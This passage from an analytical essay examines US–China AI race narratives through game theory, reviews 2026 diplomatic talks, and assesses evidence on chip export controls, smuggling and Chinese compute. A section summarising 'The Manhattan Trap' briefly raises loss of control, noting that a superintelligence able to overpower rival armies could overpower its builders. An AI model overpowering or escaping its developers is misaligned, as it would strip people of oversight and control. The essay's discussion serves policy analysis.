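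Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5 − 3*p*, which is more than the 4 − 4*p* from holding back for any *p*. A government will then race even if it is certain that its rival is holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. Persuading either side that the other is racing makes no difference, because it would race anyway.

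But people who talk of a race usually claim both that the rival is racing and that the winner will gain an enormous prize. The claim about the prize can also start a race, because it changes how leaders value the outcomes. If they come to value racing alone at 3.5 instead of 3, they will hold back only while *p* is below one fifth. If they value it above 4, they will always race. A narrative could therefore turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma without changing anyone's opinion about what the rival is doing.

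### Which game are they playing?

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in effect describes a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that being first to AGI is so valuable that each country has reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. Both would know the technology was dangerous, but each would be more afraid of losing the race.

The best way to tell a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma is to look at what a government does after learning that its rival is not racing. It should slow down in a trust dilemma but carry on in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the missile gap did not exist, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But this test is hard to apply to a single case, because a government may also keep building to please its armed forces or because it has already committed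 the money.

Leaders' interest in inspections would be further evidence of which dilemma they face. Inspections can be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, because neither side wants to race if the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still want to cheat whenever it could get away with it, so an agreement would also need penalties large enough to deter cheating. Private records would be especially useful, above all intelligence assessments of the rival's plans and records of what leaders decided after reading them.

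American behaviour so far does not fit either game well. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a very large prize, but he has also let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* takes the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race. Selling better chips to the main rival would be a strange decision if American leaders believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others.

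### Have American words changed Chinese policy?

China has responded to American controls. Werner lists its restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and its efforts to make more of its own chipmaking tools. She presents these as retaliation for American trade restrictions, not as a response to American speeches. The $47.5 billion chip fund followed two earlier rounds within ten years, so China was subsidising chips before the recent talk of AGI.

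The effect of race talk is easiest to separate from the effect of export controls in the summer of 2025. In July the White House declared a race for global dominance but also loosened the controls by letting Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. Later Chinese plans show little sign that race talk alone pushed Beijing towards AGI. The AI+ Initiative, published a month afterwards, did not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentioned it only cautiously. This is weak evidence against such an effect, since officials had probably written much of the AI+ Initiative before July, and China could have changed plans that it did not publish.

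Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction is the clearest example of American words changing Chinese policy. It led Chinese officials to steer developers away from the H20 and encouraged China to rely on its own chips, which is different from racing to AGI. American race talk may also have weakened advocates of restraint in China, as a participant at the 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained, but there is no sign that this changed a particular policy.

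There is better evidence of Chinese influence on the American debate than of the reverse, since Americans used China's 2017 AI plan in their own policy arguments. American announcements may also have affected the debate in China, but the public record does not show that they set off a Chinese race to AGI.

### The Manhattan Trap

Even if the race is real, joining it may be a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a race to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly every intellectual task. They accept for the sake of argument the two assumptions behind such a race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

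If superintelligence would let the United States defeat any rival, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare time for safety. Racing also produces no lasting lead if China can steal the research, and preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

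A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Developers would then have very little time to work out how to control the system. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower the country that built it. Even if the developers kept control, a few people in a company or government would hold immense power over everyone else, which could destroy the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

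Katzke and Futerman show why leaders might race to build superintelligence even if they think it is dangerous. Suppose American officials think that building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. They also see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will choose to build, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. If an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, holding back would be safer.

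They therefore see the choice as a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a government should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 89 percent likely to be racing. Inspections could therefore provide enough reassurance without being perfect. For the same reason, race talk could start a race only if it made leaders almost certain of a rival's project.

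This conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Someone who expects to keep control of it, and doubts that China would dare to attack, will value racing alone much more highly. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the country ahead could use some of it for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* replies that his plan works only if China stands by while the United States builds superintelligence and American leaders slow down for safety when needed. It notes that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether such a system would be safe.

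In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon denies that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. To win safely, a country would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or stop nearly all of its missiles, with a system it could never test under real conditions. The enemy could also use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, countries have less reason to race and less reason to attack a country that does. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A country might launch a preventive attack because it feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, even if such an advantage was technically impossible.

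The contributors also disagree about inspections and speed. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI, because its military and civilian uses are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on Vaynman and Volpe's earlier research, agree about AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be easier to spot because it would need the very largest data centres. They admit that more efficient training methods could change that. Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer, since it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other can do.

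### Is the narrative about race in the other sense?

Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that critics of the AI arms race have focused on war and unsafe technology and given too little attention to racism. Her title refers to the "yellow peril", an old Western fear that East Asian people would overrun or dominate the West. In her view, similar anti-Chinese ideas shape today's talk of an AI race and help turn a dispute between governments into a clash of civilisations.

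One objection is that rivalry can explain much of the same language. Americans also exaggerated the strength of the Soviet Union. In Singer's Taiwanese survey, information about Chinese competition made people more willing to pay for export controls, a result that anti-Chinese racism is unlikely to explain. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the narrative largely to officials and commentators who see AI as vital to national security and ideological competition, a view that could arise between any two powerful states with opposed political systems.

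But rivalry and racism can reinforce each other, and McInerney's argument does not require racism to be the original cause. Racism may matter more in determining whom officials and employers suspect. Chip controls apply to companies and countries, but officials and employers can suspect individual engineers of spying because of their Chinese ancestry, even if they are American citizens. A good test would be whether Americans treat Chinese-born scientists more harshly than scientists from other rival states, such as Russia, who have similar jobs and access to secrets.

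### Talks and calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, some of the best-known advocates of beating China began calling for a slower pace of AI development, which suggests that race talk does not make cooperation impossible. Dario Amodei, who had urged democracies to develop AI quickly two years earlier, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. It proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic adopted the first measure on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

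Others still argued in terms of a race. In August Mark Zuckerberg had called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

Yet later that month Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese foreign ministry used "AI" in announcing a "China-US AI Dialogue".

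On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said neither country should have illusions about their differences. That spring he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

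Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said his country opposed "globalist" regulation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they nevertheless agreed to establish basic safety rules. That claim needs confirmation, because both Veja and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) emphasised the leaders' disagreement.

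A government can talk about winning a race and still negotiate with its rival, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. But talk of a race may limit what the two sides are willing to discuss. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The known plans for the dialogue involve sharing information, which need not slow either country down.

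Sharing information could still reduce the danger of a self-fulfilling race. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Beijing might think Washington had ordered an attack. A quick, believable explanation could keep the accident from convincing Chinese leaders that the United States was racing for military dominance. The investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel for sharing this information will be useful only if the two governments agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

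Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks Trump felt free to hold these talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. If so, a president who feared China was about to overtake it might be much less willing to talk. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

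## Have the chip controls worked?

The controls have probably left China with much less AI computing power than it would otherwise have, and they have helped keep its chip factories years behind. Their effect on Chinese AI models is harder to measure. Chinese developers have kept the gap with American ones to about six months by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and making good use of the ones they have. Very little public evidence shows whether the controls have held back China's military.

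### Four aims and what would have happened anyway

American officials have wanted the controls to do at least four things: deny China advanced chips, slow Chinese chipmaking, preserve an American lead in AI models and limit military use. The controls can achieve one aim and miss another. For example, a Chinese laboratory that trains an excellent model on rented American chips narrows the American lead without helping Chinese chipmakers.

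Judging success at any of these requires estimating what would have happened without the controls. For chips, the question is how many of them Chinese companies would have bought. For chipmaking, it is how far Chinese factories would have advanced with the best foreign machines, and whether Beijing would have spent as much on those factories. For military use, it is what weapons designers would have done with better hardware.

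The gap between American and Chinese models does not alone show whether the chip controls worked, because the size of the gap without them is unknown. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one. If it would have been level without the controls, they gained the United States six months. If it would have been six months behind anyway, they had no effect on the gap. If it would have been nine months behind, because developers with plenty of chips had less reason to learn to use them efficiently, the controls narrowed the gap by three months. The gap can also change for reasons unrelated to chip controls, such as higher American spending or Chinese distillation of American models.

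### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The measure ignores memory and software. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, though it may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies have obtained in four ways:

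| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading chip designers had produced. A colleague who worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models reached almost the same figure. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten.

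Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a lower share, based on customs records and production data. Since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 percent has ended up in the United States. The two estimates are compatible, because ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 percent, without the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

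Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If Chinese buyers had taken a fifth of those 20 million H100 equivalents, there would be 4 million in China, more than twice the current number. This estimate is rough, because Nvidia's revenue in those years included a lot of gaming hardware and Chinese companies might not have matched the American boom in data centres. But it would have to be more than double the true figure for the controls to have had no effect on China's supply.

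Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so that many would have roughly doubled ChinaTalk's total. Washington had approved H200 sales by then, but China in effect blocked the imports, so the shortage of H200s in China is not evidence that American controls work.

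### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made the estimate in two ways:

- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found somewhere between 10 and 80 percent of the total. This gave a median of about 530,000.
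- It multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave about 700,000.

ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips is similar, but the two estimates partly share a source. ChinaTalk started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch used parts of the same work to count dealers. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

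If Epoch's median is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power but only 3 percent of the world's. In that case, many chips got past the controls, but far too few to give China equal access. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones because Nvidia won't service them, although other engineers might be able to.

ChinaTalk estimated that China gained more computing power by renting chips overseas than by smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, puts renting at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggling at a fifth. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use distant data centres for large training runs, because of delays in sending data. Later reporting suggests that they did. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in MeriTalk's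 *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas.

Whether renting computing power counts as a failure of the controls depends on their aim. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have deliberately allowed it. Renting let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers and gave the United States the option of cutting off access later. Someone who wanted to deny China computing power would call it a loophole. The rule of November 2026 began to cut off that access, but Hindustan Times cites a Chinese consultant who thinks middlemen might be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan instead.

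### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

A country's output of computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. Epoch AI estimated both for the leading Chinese and American chip companies in 2026:

| Company | Chips | H100 equivalents per chip (average) | Total H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

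Nvidia sells about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as fast, so the total computing power it sells is about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei's total is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or up to 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Huawei accounts for roughly three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count, so adding its Chinese competitors would bring the figure to about 5 percent.

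Other researchers give lower estimates for Huawei. The Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce only 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei would reach 4 percent of Nvidia's output even if it made 2 million chips. These estimates depend on company plans, leaks and assumptions about factories that outsiders cannot inspect, but the differences among them are small compared with the gap they show.

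Memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip needs a processor with stacks of very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Epoch calculated Huawei's output by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source, including old stocks and smuggling. Half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory that is easier to make in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a generation of HBM that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it produces is usable.

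Huawei also depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for most of its new processors. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia uses at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. However, one version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and will probably cost half as much. The two could therefore offer equal value for money on work that depends mainly on moving data in and out of memory, as running a chatbot often does.

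Some of Huawei's earlier progress came from TSMC rather than Chinese factories. TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says he does not know how many Ascend chips the Chinese company SMIC made. If TSMC made most of them, American enforcement and Chinese chipmaking were both worse than they seemed.

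SMIC might have trailed TSMC even without controls, since advanced chips are very hard to make. But China's most serious shortages are in lithography machines and HBM, which the United States and its allies restrict. Meanwhile, its production of ordinary chips is growing, and SMIC's total monthly capacity rose by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, according to figures in the Global Times. This pattern is good evidence that the controls have slowed advanced chipmaking.

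### How far behind are Chinese models?

According to Hindustan Times, Chinese developers had been only about six months behind American ones for some time. The gap may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a possible lag of up to nine months in its headline.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones don't measure the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch's three-month figure, for example, covered open-weight models from any country. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, but they can keep stronger models private, and American companies publish open-weight models too.

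Laboratories whose models get similar test scores can also differ greatly in capacity, because one with more chips can run more experiments, release new models more often and serve more people. Most companies that build products with AI need far fewer chips. Jia Zijian, who runs a Chinese education technology firm, told AFP that few such companies train their own models and that the restrictions had barely affected them, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports. The controls could therefore preserve an American lead in the most powerful models while doing little to slow the spread of AI through Chinese industry.

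### What did DeepSeek's R1 show?

In January 2025, more than two years after the first controls, DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with the best American ones at reasoning.

Critics took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that even Eric Schmidt, who led the commission that recommended tighter controls in 2021, has effectively admitted that the controls sped up Chinese progress. In this view, engineers who cannot buy more chips learn to get more out of each one.

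Supporters reply that DeepSeek bought its chips before effective controls existed. The company said it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s before then, so DeepSeek's training run needed less than 2 percent of them. In their view, R1 is evidence that the 2022 rule set the wrong limit, but not evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. Some American lawmakers say that DeepSeek also used restricted chips and extracted abilities from American models, which would mean that enforcement failed.

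R1 alone is not enough evidence to choose between these readings, but they predict different outcomes. If chips matter little, later Chinese models should have kept improving without their developers complaining about hardware. If DeepSeek was relying on chips it had already bought, it should have run short of them as American companies moved on to larger clusters.

DeepSeek's statements support the second expectation. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the company has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that the company still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100.

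Other companies said much the same after the United States restricted overseas data centres in November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

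Chip controls don't cause every model delay, though developers may find them a convenient excuse. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but was already behind schedule on 26 November. The new rule had been in force for only a week by then, so it probably didn't cause the whole delay. American companies had also been making distillation harder. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says that losing access to American models' answers mainly slows the refinement of existing models, while losing overseas chips mainly hurts the huge initial training runs behind a new flagship.

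Still, Lau and Wu had little reason to exaggerate a weakness to investors, and DeepSeek was complaining about its shortage well before the latest rule. The later evidence suggests that the controls do constrain Chinese developers but have not kept them far behind the leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

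### Has the Chinese military gone without?

Officials gave limiting military use as their main legal ground for the first rule, but it is the aim with the least public evidence. That evidence concerns small purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists contracts and requests for bids for restricted chips in China. A state-owned institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s, which have needed an American licence since 2022. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help operate a container terminal remotely.

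The buyers' stated purposes are civilian. Even if they passed the chips to a weapons laboratory, a handful would be too few to train a large model, though they might be enough to run a small one. Controls on millions of chips will never stop every order for four chips. They might stop a military project that needed thousands, but such a project would not advertise for bids, so its absence from public records doesn't show whether the controls worked.

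The Cairo Review argues that the controls miss their military target because China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. But armed forces can adopt a civilian company's finished model, as researchers linked to the Chinese military did with Meta's. The Review is more persuasive when it doubts that a Chinese military supplier would ever put sensitive data in a foreign data centre. This suggests that restricting rented chips does more to protect the American lead than to limit military use.

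### What the controls have cost

The best-known econometric study of the costs is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three colleagues. It examines how American suppliers fared when the US government put their Chinese customers under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell relative to the market, reducing their combined value by about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. Suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, but the researchers found no sign that supply chains moved to the United States or friendly countries.

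That figure covers many products besides AI chips, so it is not the cost of the 2022 and 2023 rules. A fall in share prices also reflects what investors expected a company to lose, which may differ from its actual losses. The Cairo Review puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, including harm to research budgets, but gives no calculation.

Nvidia probably lost less than its old Chinese revenue suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations says the company can barely keep up with American demand. If so, other customers probably bought most of the chips that China could not. But if demand elsewhere weakens, Nvidia will lose a sale for each order it cannot fill in China.

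Chinese customers may also not come back. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least on paper, after official H20 sales stopped. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. American suppliers would then have lost most of the Chinese market, although a large share of a small supply would not make China the equal of the United States. Beijing's purchase bans also contributed to the shift to Chinese chips, so lifting the American controls might not reverse it.

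China has retaliated through materials as well. In 2025 it cut off supplies of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and of the magnets themselves. The Cairo Review mentions production stoppages at makers of electric cars. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs at the time, so chip controls were only one of the provocations. According to SemiAnalysis, Lutnick said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to get the shipments restarted. If he was right, the retaliation led the United States to loosen its chip controls.

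### How much of this does the race framing explain?

Belief in a race helps explain why the controls covered all of China and chipmaking machines, which is where they have worked best. Controls on known military users alone would not have limited Alibaba's data centres, and would probably have left SMIC freer to buy foreign machines and Huawei freer to buy memory.

Talk of a race also gave Chinese buyers advance warning. A company that hears American officials promise the largest possible lead can expect tighter rules and has good reason to buy early. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. Huawei stockpiled foreign processors and memory, and Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. But the US government can surprise buyers even in a declared race, as it did with the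 sudden rule of October 2022. Some of the warning came from negotiations with allies, whose controls on chipmaking machines took months to come into force.

If a government believed its own talk of a race, it would presumably have paid for enforcement. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers posted around the world, including two for China and one for all of Southeast Asia, according to City Journal, a conservative magazine that favours stricter controls. The chips in a single smuggling operation were typically worth more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget. The Trump administration asked for a 77 percent increase in BIS's budget. Politicians can present a new rule as a blow in the race, but hiring inspectors costs money and attracts little attention.

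Enforcement can move slowly, as it has with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited the company that June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month. But a Malaysian subsidiary went on receiving large shipments for eight more months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the department's permission. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations so far.

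American companies and officials have also weakened the controls. Nvidia persuaded Trump to restore H20 sales. The Commerce Department left the AI Diffusion Rule in place for a year and a half without enforcing or replacing it, while billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, The Korea Times reports. The November 2026 rule exempts systems for online shopping and social media. Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance owns TikTok, but both also develop AI models, so officials will have to work out what each company uses its different computers for.

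The market-share version of the race argument made such exceptions easier to defend, because a company could present its own sales as a national victory. That argument also helps explain the reversals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that in January 2026 Washington was reopening H200 sales to China while Congress was considering limits on renting the same kind of hardware. The two moves sent mixed signals about US goals. Allies have noticed that the controls also burden their companies. The Cairo Review says that Japan and the Netherlands were still resisting some American demands in 2025, including limits on what their citizens may do for Chinese chipmakers.

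But the race framing does not explain every failure. Smugglers respond to prices, so they would have responded to a ban whatever its justification. Small agencies often struggle to police large industries. Performance limits also go out of date regardless of why they were set, as they did for supercomputers in the 1990s.

Some people would say that race talk can't be blamed for the weaknesses of the controls, because without it there would have been no controls. The Cairo Review opposes the controls, but its account of their origin supports this view. In its telling, researchers worried about the misuse of AI in general first proposed restricting computing power, and the proposal became policy after officials and think tanks identified China as the main danger. A general worry about misuse might never have overcome the objections of Nvidia and the toolmakers.

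This is plausible for the countrywide limits on chips and machines, but the United States was already restricting Chinese supercomputer builders in 2015 and would probably have continued. The realistic alternative to the 2022 controls was therefore a narrower set aimed at military users. Those would have cost American companies less and given China less reason to retaliate. They would also have let Chinese laboratories buy most of the chips they wanted, and the laboratories' inability to do so now is the strongest evidence that the present controls work.
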